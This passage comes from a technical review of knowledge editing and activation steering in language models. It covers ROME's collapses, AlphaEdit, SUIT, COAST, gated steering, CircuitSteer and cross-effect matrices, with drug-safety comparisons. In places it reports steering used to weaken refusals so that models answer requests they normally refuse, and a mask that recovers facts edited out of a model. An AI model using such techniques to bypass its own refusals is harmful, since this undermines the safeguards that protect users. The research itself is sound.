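Some evidence suggested that the collapses had a more ordinary cause than the fragility of a densely connected system, in which one small change sets off failures everywhere. Edits from the CounterFact dataset caused collapses, while edits from zsRE, another common dataset, caused none. Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, searched the original code for an explanation and found nothing. They then rewrote the program from scratch with the same equation, and the collapses disappeared.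 The new version edited facts about as well as the old one.

*The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains why, and credits Gupta and Anumanchipalli's group with finding the same fault independently. The formula uses k\* in several places, and all of them should use the same vector. The original code used the subject's key averaged over random preceding texts in one place and the key of the bare subject name in the others. The denominator was therefore the overlap between two different keys, which can be close to zero even when neither key is small.

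In the two-dimensional example, the denominator is the edited key's overlap with itself, which is 2. If the code had used (2, −0.9) as the second copy of the key, the denominator would have been 0.5 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.1. With the same numerator, the weight change would be 20 times too large, and the key (2, 0) would move by ten times the intended shift instead of half. The real errors in GPT-2 XL were bigger, with the denominator averaging 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that wrecked the model.

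Most edits did no such harm because the two keys usually resemble each other. In nearly all the collapses in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier context, and its activations in these models are very different from those of later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompt, the bare key became normal. Llama 2 normally avoids this problem because its tokenizer puts a special token first. It still collapsed after some edits, in a pattern that remains unexplained.

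Using the average key throughout stopped the collapses in all three models. For the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But only 5 per cent of those edits now worked, because the test prompts still began with the subject, which produced the unusual key. When random text was put before the test prompt as well, all of the edits worked, but only 17 per cent carried over to other wordings.

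So these collapses are poor evidence that models are fragile networks. The program mistakenly multiplied a matrix update by a huge factor, and a change that large would probably ruin a model however its parts were connected. Gupta and Anumanchipalli identified the bad edits partly by the size of the weight change, and anyone can run the same check before using an edited model.

### What remains after many edits

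Correcting the keys does not make repeated editing safe. Each edit adds its own rank-one change to W and moves other values by its own r. Suppose each edit shifts the same unrelated value by 1 per cent of a typical intended shift, in independent directions. The total shift would typically reach 10 per cent after 100 edits and 100 per cent after 10,000. If the directions agreed, it would reach 100 per cent after 100 edits.

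Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited models on eight tasks, including reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With ROME, performance fluctuated and drifted downwards over 20 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and 10 to LLaMA. Another method, which modifies individual neurons, brought LLaMA close to zero on every task after a single edit. ROME's sudden collapses probably do not explain the decline, because they do not occur on zsRE, the dataset used in these tests. Gu and colleagues attribute the harm to weight changes larger than the edits need. Keeping only the entries of each update that were largest relative to the original weights, and zeroing the rest, reduced the harm and retained over 94 per cent of the editing performance.

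Other methods break down too. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, almost every combination of method and model tested collapsed within dozens of successive edits. Those tests used facts that had already broken a model in single ROME edits, so the results show a worst case rather than a typical one. With Gupta and Anumanchipalli's version of ROME, GPT-J kept its general abilities through a long series of edits, as measured by four language tasks. How many edits a model can take depends heavily on the method, the facts and the tests.

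### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits, assuming that a fact should be edited where it is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

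Edits generally did not work better where tracing found the fact, as they should have if the assumption held. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

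Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other measures of success, a second dataset and model, and editing methods whose results varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that copied the noisy prompts of causal tracing, but even there it added only about 3 percentage points to the variance explained.

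Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact through the model, but an edit needs a place where the new signal can outweigh the others, which may be somewhere else. Tracing did help identify which token to edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average.

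Later studies mostly agree. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models also found the choice of layer to be a better predictor than tracing, and it proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. Tracing may also produce different results for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

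*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest exception, in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. These correlations concern which layers work well overall. They do not show that tracing a particular fact reveals the best layer for editing that fact, which is what Hase and colleagues tested.

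Conversely, a successful edit is very weak evidence that the researcher has found where the model stores the relevant information. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that such edits, even at random locations, could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

### Replaced or overridden?

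If an edit at one layer can outweigh the other layers, the original fact may still be in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to recover the original answers. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and trained a single mask, which sets chosen positions in the edited matrix to zero, for all of them. They trained the mask to make the model prefer the original answer while zeroing few positions and keeping the model's other behaviour close to normal.

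The resulting mask removed 10 per cent of the weights in the edited matrix. The researchers then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in 0.2 per cent of cases. With the mask, they preferred it in 82 per cent, and in 77 per cent their top prediction matched the unedited model's. Masks for two newer models, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5, restored the preference in 79 and 68 per cent of unseen cases.

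The mask contains no information about the facts in the new test, so the old answers must have come from the model itself, where at least most of them survived in some usable form. The mask may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be correct, since the training and test facts covered the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. But this could explain only part of the effect, because the mask still restored the preference on ten other relations, in 77 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2.

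Holmov and colleagues propose that ROME works by overriding the old answer with a stronger signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and attention heads in later layers passed this signal on strongly, while later MLPs changed little. The mask removed the excess attention and left the MLPs' contributions largely intact. In LLaMA-3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly stronger, but attention rose sharply in later layers, and the mask removed this increase too.

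The evidence for a single mechanism behind all edits is less complete. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so more than a third of the edits succeeded without the masked weights. A cruder method, setting to zero the 30 per cent of weights that an edit had changed most, also restored the original preference in over 90 per cent of cases. This supports the view that the old facts survive, but it suggests that many ways of weakening the new signal will reveal them.

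Holmov and colleagues argue that overriding could also explain why an edit fails to reach related facts, because the knowledge the model derives those facts from has not changed. But it cannot be the only reason, because when Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5 per cent gave the old answer. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave an unrelated one. That share understates the role of overriding, since the old answer was correct for some questions and so was not counted as an error. Still, many edits seem to disturb related facts without updating them.

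Whether the old fact's survival matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer who wants a model to give a firm's new address may not care if the old one is still in the weights. It matters a great deal to someone trying to delete private or dangerous information from a model that others can download. Holmov and colleagues trained their mask for ROME in about 40 hours on a graphics processor, and it worked on facts they had not used in training.

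## Interventions designed with the rest of the network in view

ROME's formula partly accounts for the rest of the model, because its matrix C makes an edit disturb the most common key directions less. Newer methods go much further. Some try to hold everything else fixed while they change the target, some act only on inputs that need the intervention, and some act at several connected layers. Developers can also train a model so that its functions are easier to separate. These approaches address different causes of collateral effects, so evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

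### Protecting stored facts during an edit

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a large sample of keys for facts that the model should keep. Let K₀ be the matrix of those keys. If a weight change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the edited layer gives the same output as before for every protected key. To find such changes, AlphaEdit looks for directions that the protected keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues near zero. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ strips a weight change of everything the protected keys would notice. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the problem that AlphaEdit then solves:

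minimise ‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Here K holds the keys of the facts to edit, R the intended shifts in their values, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The first term makes the edit work, the second keeps the weight change small, and the third protects earlier edits. The problem has an exact solution:

ΔP = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose keys have three dimensions and the protected keys use only the first two. If the edited key is (2, 1, 1), the projection keeps only its third component, so the weight change can act only on the third dimension. Without the second term, the edited key's output shifts by the full intended amount and the protected keys' outputs stay the same. But the output for a key missing from the sample, such as (0, 0, 3), would shift by three times the intended amount. If the edited key were (2, 1, 0.1), the weight change would have to be ten times as large to achieve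 the same edit. The second term limits such large changes but also weakens the edit.

Park and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once over several layers, and with their own method, SUIT. The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits from CounterFact in batches of 100. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are average scores on six general benchmarks.

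| Method | New answer given | New answer on rewordings | Neighbouring facts kept | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0 | 100 | 63.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 | 62.2 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 | 63.0 |

Far more edits succeeded with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit preserved hardly more of the neighbouring facts. General benchmark scores fell by about one point in a model that had lost more than two-thirds of the neighbouring facts tested, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the loss.

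The loss seems to come from parts of the key that many subjects share, such as whatever marks a word as a proper noun. On neighbouring facts, 81 per cent of AlphaEdit's unwanted shift (measured by squared length) came through these shared parts. SUIT estimates them from the keys of 10,000 subjects and removes them from the edited key before applying AlphaEdit's formula, which reduced their share of the shift to 2 per cent. It also restricts the change in the residual stream to two directions, one that promotes the new answer and one that supports the old. Most of the protection came from removing the shared parts, which by itself preserved 74.7 per cent of neighbouring facts, compared with 44.6 per cent for the two-direction restriction. However, fewer edits carried over to rewordings when only the shared parts were removed.

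The size of these losses depends on how strict the test is. The table counts a neighbouring fact as kept only if the model still produces the right answer. On a looser test, where the model need only assign the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new one, AlphaEdit kept 72.7 per cent and SUIT 84.4. Both methods also keep fewer neighbouring facts as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, SUIT kept 19.5 per cent and AlphaEdit 12.8 on the stricter test.

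Park and colleagues also made 100 single edits from the popular subjects in RippleEdits. AlphaEdit and SUIT both preserved every other correct answer to the edited question, whereas MEMIT preserved 7 per cent. But AlphaEdit and SUIT did poorly on wanted changes. The models got only 21.0 per cent of logical consequences right with AlphaEdit and 25.7 per cent with SUIT, and none of the facts that lead through the subject. This is unsurprising, because the objective does not include these changes.

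AlphaEdit preserved other facts about the edited subject in 59.7 per cent of cases, and SUIT did so in 50.0 per cent. The projection can do little to protect these facts because they share the edited fact's key. SUIT's lower figure may be due to chance, or concentrating the edit on what is specific to a subject may put that subject's other facts at greater risk. This kind of protection reduces off-target effects but leaves on-target side effects largely unchanged.

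### Choosing the least disruptive push

COAST applies a softer version of the same idea to steering. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start with an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length 1, and look for a new activation x. For any other feature with direction f, steering changes the readout by f·(x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all other features, which works out as

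J = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of features, so they substitute the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Directions that the model uses often or strongly then become expensive to disturb. COAST minimises J under two conditions: x must have length 1, and d·x must equal a chosen value α, which sets how far to steer. The solution has the form

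x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − ½μd)

with λ and μ chosen to satisfy the two conditions.

Suppose d is (1, 0, 0), h is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.6. If equal changes in every direction do equal damage, the best choice is to rotate h straight towards d, which gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If changes in the second dimension instead do nine times as much damage as changes in the third, the best choice is roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which almost preserves the second component and reduces the third more. Under this weighting, switching from the first choice to the second reduces the damage from 0.155 to 0.065, excluding the change along d, which is the same for both.

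In tests on four models, the target behaviour was answering requests that the models normally refuse. COAST did much better than adding a vector, with up to 20 per cent higher accuracy on general tasks at the same success on the target behaviour. The comparison with the straight rotation is more informative, because that method differs from COAST only in treating changes in all directions as equally disruptive. The table gives averages over a range of strengths, in per cent.

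| Model | Target success, rotation | Target success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Information about the rest of the network made almost no difference here. Each of the six accuracy tests has only 100 questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. Most of COAST's advantage over vector addition must come from features it shares with plain rotation. Unlike the version of vector addition tested, both methods preserve the activation's length and aim for a weaker alignment wherever the activation has little to do with the target.

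The experiments also used an approximation, a single step of gradient descent starting from the rotated activation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that finer tuning would remove the cases where plain rotation did better. It might also reveal a larger benefit, but that would need to be tested.

Another piece of evidence offered for J as a measure of damage is its correlation with accuracy across steering strengths in Qwen2.5-14B, which was stronger than −0.9 on each of the six tests. But stronger steering raises J and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with steering strength would show a strong negative correlation. A better check would be whether J predicts which of several interventions of equal size does more harm.

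Even a perfect solution to COAST's problem would not reduce on-target side effects. The second condition fixes the readout along d, so any later component that uses d receives the same changed signal whichever x the method picks.

AlphaEdit and COAST are also limited to protecting what their designers sampled. AlphaEdit protects keys that resemble those in K₀, and COAST protects whatever is prominent in web text. A capability that rarely appears there, such as reading an uncommon language, adds little to Σ, so COAST does little to avoid disturbing it. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers can use a different corpus or give some features extra weight. These adjustments help with side effects the developers have already thought of.

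### Steering only when it is needed

Much of the damage from steering occurs on inputs that didn't need it. A vector that makes insults less likely also changes the model's activations while it is solving equations. Conditional steering first measures the activation, then uses that measurement to determine whether or how strongly to apply the vector.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each steered layer. In their method, DSAS, the new activation is

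h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

where T is any steering method and g is a number between 0 and 1. With T(h) = h + 10v, a gate of 0.9 gives a push of 9 and a gate of 0.05 gives a push of 0.5. The gate is a simple classifier:

g = σ(θ·h + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and θ and b are trained to separate examples of the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones. For toxicity, 32 sentences of each kind were enough. If steering at an early layer has already moved the activation away from the toxic examples, the gates at later layers partly close.

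Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods under the same limits on side effects. They set each method to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 per cent or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, by more than 3 per cent. The table shows the remaining toxicity, in per cent. CAST uses a yes-or-no rule to decide whether to steer, and AlphaSteer uses a projection like AlphaEdit's to avoid changing protected activations.

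| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding the gate helped in all three models, and also when it was combined with two other steering methods. This is better evidence than COAST's because the direction is the same with and without the gate. Making steering conditional is not enough by itself, though, since both CAST and AlphaSteer left more toxicity on Gemma than unconditional steering did.

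The limit on side effects covers Wikipedia text and exam questions, where a good gate should stay almost shut, so it is little evidence of what happens when the gate opens. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale, three unconditional methods derailed the story, two of them by switching to computer code, while the gated versions continued it. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, one gated version continued with a sentence about the monkey living in a text file, so the gate had confined the damage to relevant inputs but had not reduced it there.

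Conditional steering is the only approach here that can limit an on-target side effect without changing the model's training. An EGFR inhibitor that worked the same way would act in the tumour but not in the skin. A gate that turns steering on for some inputs works as long as the wanted and unwanted uses of a feature occur on different inputs. But if a model needs to re-check its work to get a hard problem right, a gate that opens whenever re-checking begins will remove it on that problem too.

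A gate is also limited by its training examples. In DSAS, 32 neutral sentences represent everything the model should keep doing. Goyal and Daumé found that steered models failed mostly on adversarial versions of harmful requests, and a classifier trained on plain sentences could misclassify those too. The main tests of DSAS did not include inputs designed to cause such errors.

### Acting at several connected layers

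A push at one layer may fade as later layers respond to it, and pushes at several layers may work against each other. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, try to choose pushes that reinforce one another. Their method uses sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Run the model on prompts that show the target behaviour and on contrasting prompts.
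2. Link an entry in one dictionary to an entry in the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine above 0.10.
3. Score each link by how much more often it occurs on the target prompts, and keep the best 30.
4. At each layer, average the directions of the entries that remain, and add a multiple of the result to the residual stream.

The links are correlations, so they do not prove that one feature drives the next. The researchers rely on the steering results to show that the chosen directions matter.

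The tests of CircuitSteer covered toxicity (with two sets of prompts), expressions of anger, and sycophancy, in both models. It was the only one of nine methods to reduce the behaviour by at least 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all eight tests while keeping perplexity within set limits. One of its eight reductions could have been due to chance. Other methods often had larger effects in the tests where they worked. A method that adjusts individual attention heads, for example, reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer.

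The limits on perplexity were loose, allowing it to rise by half or fall to a hundredth of its normal value. Some of CircuitSteer's results on Llama had perplexities around a tenth of normal, which can be a sign of repetitive text.

Saadatinia and colleagues measured other collateral effects. At a high strength, accuracy on MMLU fell from 46 to 43 per cent in Gemma and from 67.2 to 64.1 in Llama, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by about two points in each. On harmless prompts, median perplexity in Gemma rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 and 46.0 for two versions of ordinary single-layer steering. That is encouraging, but they did not first adjust the methods to have the same effect on toxic prompts, so the smaller rise could simply reflect a gentler intervention.

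### How far a steering effect spreads

An intervention at one point in a model can, in principle, affect everything downstream. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured how much of the downstream network carries the intended effect. They treated Qwen2.5-7B as a graph in which each connection carries one component's output to a later component. They compared steered and unsteered runs and ranked the connections by how much each contributed to the difference. Then they let only the top-ranked connections carry the steered signal, while the rest carried the unsteered one.

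For a direction that weakens refusal, 4.12 per cent of the candidate connections preserved 93.4 per cent of the steering effect, while an equally large random set preserved none. For sycophancy, steering lowered a judge's score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score was 39.4 when only 4.27 per cent of the connections carried the change. It was 80.0 when those connections were blocked and the rest carried the change, so steering no longer worked.

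These results suggest that an intervention's intended effect travels along a small part of the network rather than diffusing through all of it. That small part can still include many connections. The two sets contain 8,000 and 2,998, and each connection carries everything that passes between two components, which may involve many features.

The study measured only the target effect, but under full steering the other 96 per cent of connections also carried altered signals, which could have changed other behaviours. Researchers could test for this with the same technique by steering with only the selected connections carrying the change and measuring unrelated abilities. If the side effects disappeared, they must have come through the other connections, and a developer could remove them by restricting the change to the selected set. If they remained, the target effect and the side effects would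 share a path, as one would expect when later components use the same feature for several purposes.

Steering also uses less of the network than the natural behaviour does. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu made the model sycophantic with an ordinary instruction and looked for the connections responsible. When they kept only 9,776 connections, the sycophancy score fell from its normal level of 82 to 27. Keeping most of the behaviour took about 100,000. Replacing the activation along the steering direction removed 30 per cent of the model's preference for sycophantic answers, while replacing everything except that direction removed 49 per cent. Steering along the direction is an effective way to change sycophancy, but much of what produces sycophancy lies outside it. This could explain why some interventions work well in one setting and fail in another, where the model produces the same behaviour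 in a different way.

The evidence comes from one model and two behaviours, and the ranking method returns one good set of connections where there may be several.

### Training models that are easier to change

If dense connections cause collateral effects, these effects should be smaller in a model with fewer connections. Weight-sparse transformers are therefore the closest thing to a direct test of the interconnection hypothesis. They are trained with most of their weights at exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that these models do simple tasks with much smaller circuits than dense models of similar overall ability, and that the circuits were often simple enough for a person to follow. However, a sparse model needs far more computation to reach the same ability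 as a dense one.

Smaller circuits make a target easier to find, but they do not guarantee fewer side effects, because those depend on how much the circuits overlap, which cannot be determined from their size. Suppose a model has 100 components and each of two tasks uses ten of them. If the two sets are separate, ablating one task's circuit does not affect the other task. If they share three components, ablating any of the three harms both tasks.

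The OpenAI paper mainly compared circuit sizes, so it does not settle whether fewer connections reduce collateral effects. An experiment could test this by training a dense and a sparse model to the same overall loss, reducing performance on one task by the same amount in each, and measuring how much performance on the others drops. It would also have to control for superposition, because a sparse model may need to be larger to match a dense one, and the extra dimensions could let features overlap less. Any reduction in side effects could then be due to the extra dimensions rather than the sparser connections.

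Developers can also use training to control where a model stores a capability. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method in which developers choose which parameters each piece of training data may update. If text about one subject updates only one region, the model tends to store what it learns about that subject there, and the developers can later delete the region. The paper reports that this works even when they label only part of the relevant data.

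Routing changes the problem more than the other approaches do because it reserves a region in advance, whereas AlphaEdit has to find a direction that existing facts don't use. But the developer has to know before training which capabilities to separate. The rest of the model also still receives the region's output, and other capabilities may come to depend on it unless training prevents this. Deleting the region would then damage those capabilities too, which is an on-target side effect.

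### Several weak interventions or one strong one

For language models, the network pharmacologists' case for several weak hits becomes the testable claim that several weak interventions cause fewer collateral effects than one strong intervention when the total effect on the target is the same. None of the studies above tests exactly this claim, though some come close.

Simple geometry shows when spreading an intervention across several directions should reduce its side effects. Suppose four perpendicular directions each promote a behaviour equally well. Pushing by 4 along one of them changes the behaviour as much as pushing by 1 along each. If general disruption grows with the square of the push, the single push causes 16 units of disruption and the four small ones cause 4 in total. Spreading the push need not reduce side effects from overlap with other features. If every direction has a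 cosine of 0.1 with the same unrelated feature, that feature's readout moves by 0.4 either way. If the cosines are 0.1 in size but random in sign, the effects of the four small pushes partly cancel, and the readout typically moves by 0.2.

The advantage disappears if the behaviour depends on only one direction. Splitting a change along that direction across four layers achieves little, because the parts add up again in the residual stream. The claim therefore assumes that the behaviour can be changed in several independent ways with different side effects.

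Saadatinia and colleagues compared CircuitSteer with a version restricted to one layer. Each cell in the table gives the reduction in the target behaviour, then perplexity as a multiple of its normal value.

| Test | Several layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 0.075, ×1.06 | 0.057, ×0.94 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.054, ×1.04 | Outside the limits |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.090, ×0.12 | 0.090, ×0.12 |
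| Llama, sycophancy | 0.128, ×1.49 | 0.193, ×1.04 |

Intervening at several layers was clearly better in one test, but intervening at one layer was better on both measures in another. The strength at each layer stayed the same, so the intervention at several layers was larger in total. Perplexity was the only collateral effect measured in this comparison.

A second experiment varied the number of layers from one to four. With CircuitSteer's directions in Gemma, the reduction in toxicity rose from 0.040 to 0.086, and perplexity stayed just below normal. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors at the same layers, the reduction was 0.101 regardless of the number of layers, while perplexity rose from 1.31 to 6.37 times its normal value. Perhaps the first vector had already removed nearly all the toxicity, so adding more could only do harm. Testing the pharmacologists' claim would require lowering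 the strength at each layer as layers were added, to keep the reduction in toxicity constant, and then comparing a broad set of side effects.

The knowledge-editing method ROME puts a whole edit into one layer, while MEMIT divides it among five or six. After 1,000 edits in tests by Park and colleagues, ROME had ruined LLaMA3 and GPT-J, but MEMIT, working in batches of 100, had not. When MEMIT made its edits one at a time, as ROME does, it failed just as completely, with almost no successful edits and no neighbouring facts kept in any of the three models tested. Computing many edits together, so that each weight change took the others into account, apparently protected the models, whereas dividing each edit among several layers did not.

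## Checking the whole model before and after an intervention

Even network-aware interventions protect only what their designers thought to include. A developer still has to find out what else an intervention changed, preferably before anyone relies on the model. Drug developers routinely use a fixed list of checks to look for a drug's unintended effects, and their record shows how much such a list can catch and miss.

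### Safety panels for drugs

Most small-molecule drugs bind several proteins besides their target, and estimates of the average total run from 6 to 12. Companies therefore test each candidate in the laboratory against a panel of proteins known to cause harm when a drug binds them. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) describes the best-known panel, which four large companies proposed in 2012. It has 44 proteins, including 24 membrane receptors, eight ion channels and six enzymes.

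US and European regulators require one of these tests for every new drug, the test for hERG, the potassium channel that terfenadine and bepridil blocked. They also require tests for abuse potential if the drug acts on the brain. Companies largely choose the rest, and *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024) reports that their panels may differ substantially. *Safety Implications of Modulating Nuclear Receptors* compared the lists of four companies and the US regulator, the FDA, and found only three targets on all five. A typical panel has 80 to 100 targets, according to *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, an account of the FDA's research.

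Enzymes make up 31 per cent of the main targets of approved small-molecule drugs, but only 11 per cent of the panel targets in the 85 published studies that Maciag and Karamyan examined. About a fifth of the studies tested no enzymes, leaving aside kinases, a class of enzyme that the researchers counted separately. The 44-target list began as a sensible minimum, but such a list can easily become the default. One contractor, whose standard panel is identical to the list, did nearly 70 per cent of the screening.

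Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*, used genetic and drug databases to find 11,713 proteins with links to 22 organ systems that matter for safety. That is more than half of all human proteins, counting one per gene. Most are probably not serious hazards, because many of the links are only statistical and blocking a protein may do nothing if the cell can compensate. Still, 44 or even 200 targets is a small sample of that total. Liu and colleagues propose a core panel of 500.

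In 2016 the drug BIA 10-2474 led to the death of one volunteer in an early trial and caused neurological symptoms in four others. It was designed to inhibit FAAH, an enzyme that other experimental drugs had inhibited safely. *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins* (2017) found that it also inhibited several lipases, enzymes that break down fats, which one of the safer drugs did not inhibit. The 44-target panel contains no lipases, so it would not have detected this. The 2017 paper calls the cause of the harm unknown, but *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that US and European regulators attributed it to off-target toxicity.

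A longer list would still miss some side effects. The diabetes drug troglitazone caused liver failure because the body turned it into reactive products that damaged liver cells. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, standard laboratory tests did not reliably detect this. An off-target panel also cannot reveal side effects caused by acting on the intended target. Still, recently marketed drugs have significantly fewer off-target interactions than those approved more than a decade ago. Better screening is one likely reason, though chemists have also become better at designing selective molecules.

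### Steering each behaviour and measuring all the others

Like these panels, SteerScope and SteeringSafety are fixed sets of tests for a steered model. Ong and colleagues instead steered each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on all the others, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

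A side effect can appear only on prompts where the affected behaviour could come up. An arithmetic question, for example, reveals little about empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to messages from angry customers and questions about hacking. For each behaviour, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, then generated four answers to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range. With 67 behaviours and 96 prompts, this produced about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

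For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores of the measured behaviour as steering grew stronger. An entry in the matrix is

Δ = (width of the strength range) × (average slope over the prompts)

If the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 5, the score rises by Δ = 0.2 across that range.

The researchers dropped the vectors that did not reliably change their own target. Among those that remained, 33 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant in the smaller Gemma model, 49 per cent in the larger one and 50 per cent in Qwen, so the typical vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in the smaller Gemma model was 1.09, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unrequested suggestions. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than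 others. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. But this control covered just one random seed and six entries of the matrix, so it provides little information about how much the effect varies between random directions.

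### One pattern behind most of the change

The number of side effects partly depends on how finely the list divides behaviour. If the list had ten near-synonyms for initiative, one change would count ten times. A better measure is how many independent patterns the matrix contains. In all three models, a single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance. It ranges from answers with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions to answers that are short and punchy.

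The pattern does not seem to come from the list of behaviours or the judge. When the judge scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. Length alone does not account for the pattern either, since a model based on changes in length explained at most 19 per cent of the matrix.

A developer could therefore learn a lot from checking whether a vector makes answers more elaborate. But this check would miss many individual side effects, because in 43 to 50 per cent of the significant ones, most of the change lay outside the main pattern. In the two Gemma models, safety behaviours followed this pattern less closely than other behaviours did, so a vector could change how the model handles risky requests without much change in how detailed its answers are.

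### Why similarity between directions is a poor guide

Researchers can also look for side effects with less computation by comparing steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviours have high cosine similarity, steering one behaviour should also change the other. The geometric overlap implies this only if later components read a behaviour along the same direction that researchers use to steer it.

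Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, a difference that cosine similarity can't capture because it is symmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps longer answers have more room for caveats, while answers that focus on uncertainty cover less of the topic. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. Most of these opposite-sign pairs held up in a stricter test of each pair, including all 39 in the smaller Gemma model and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

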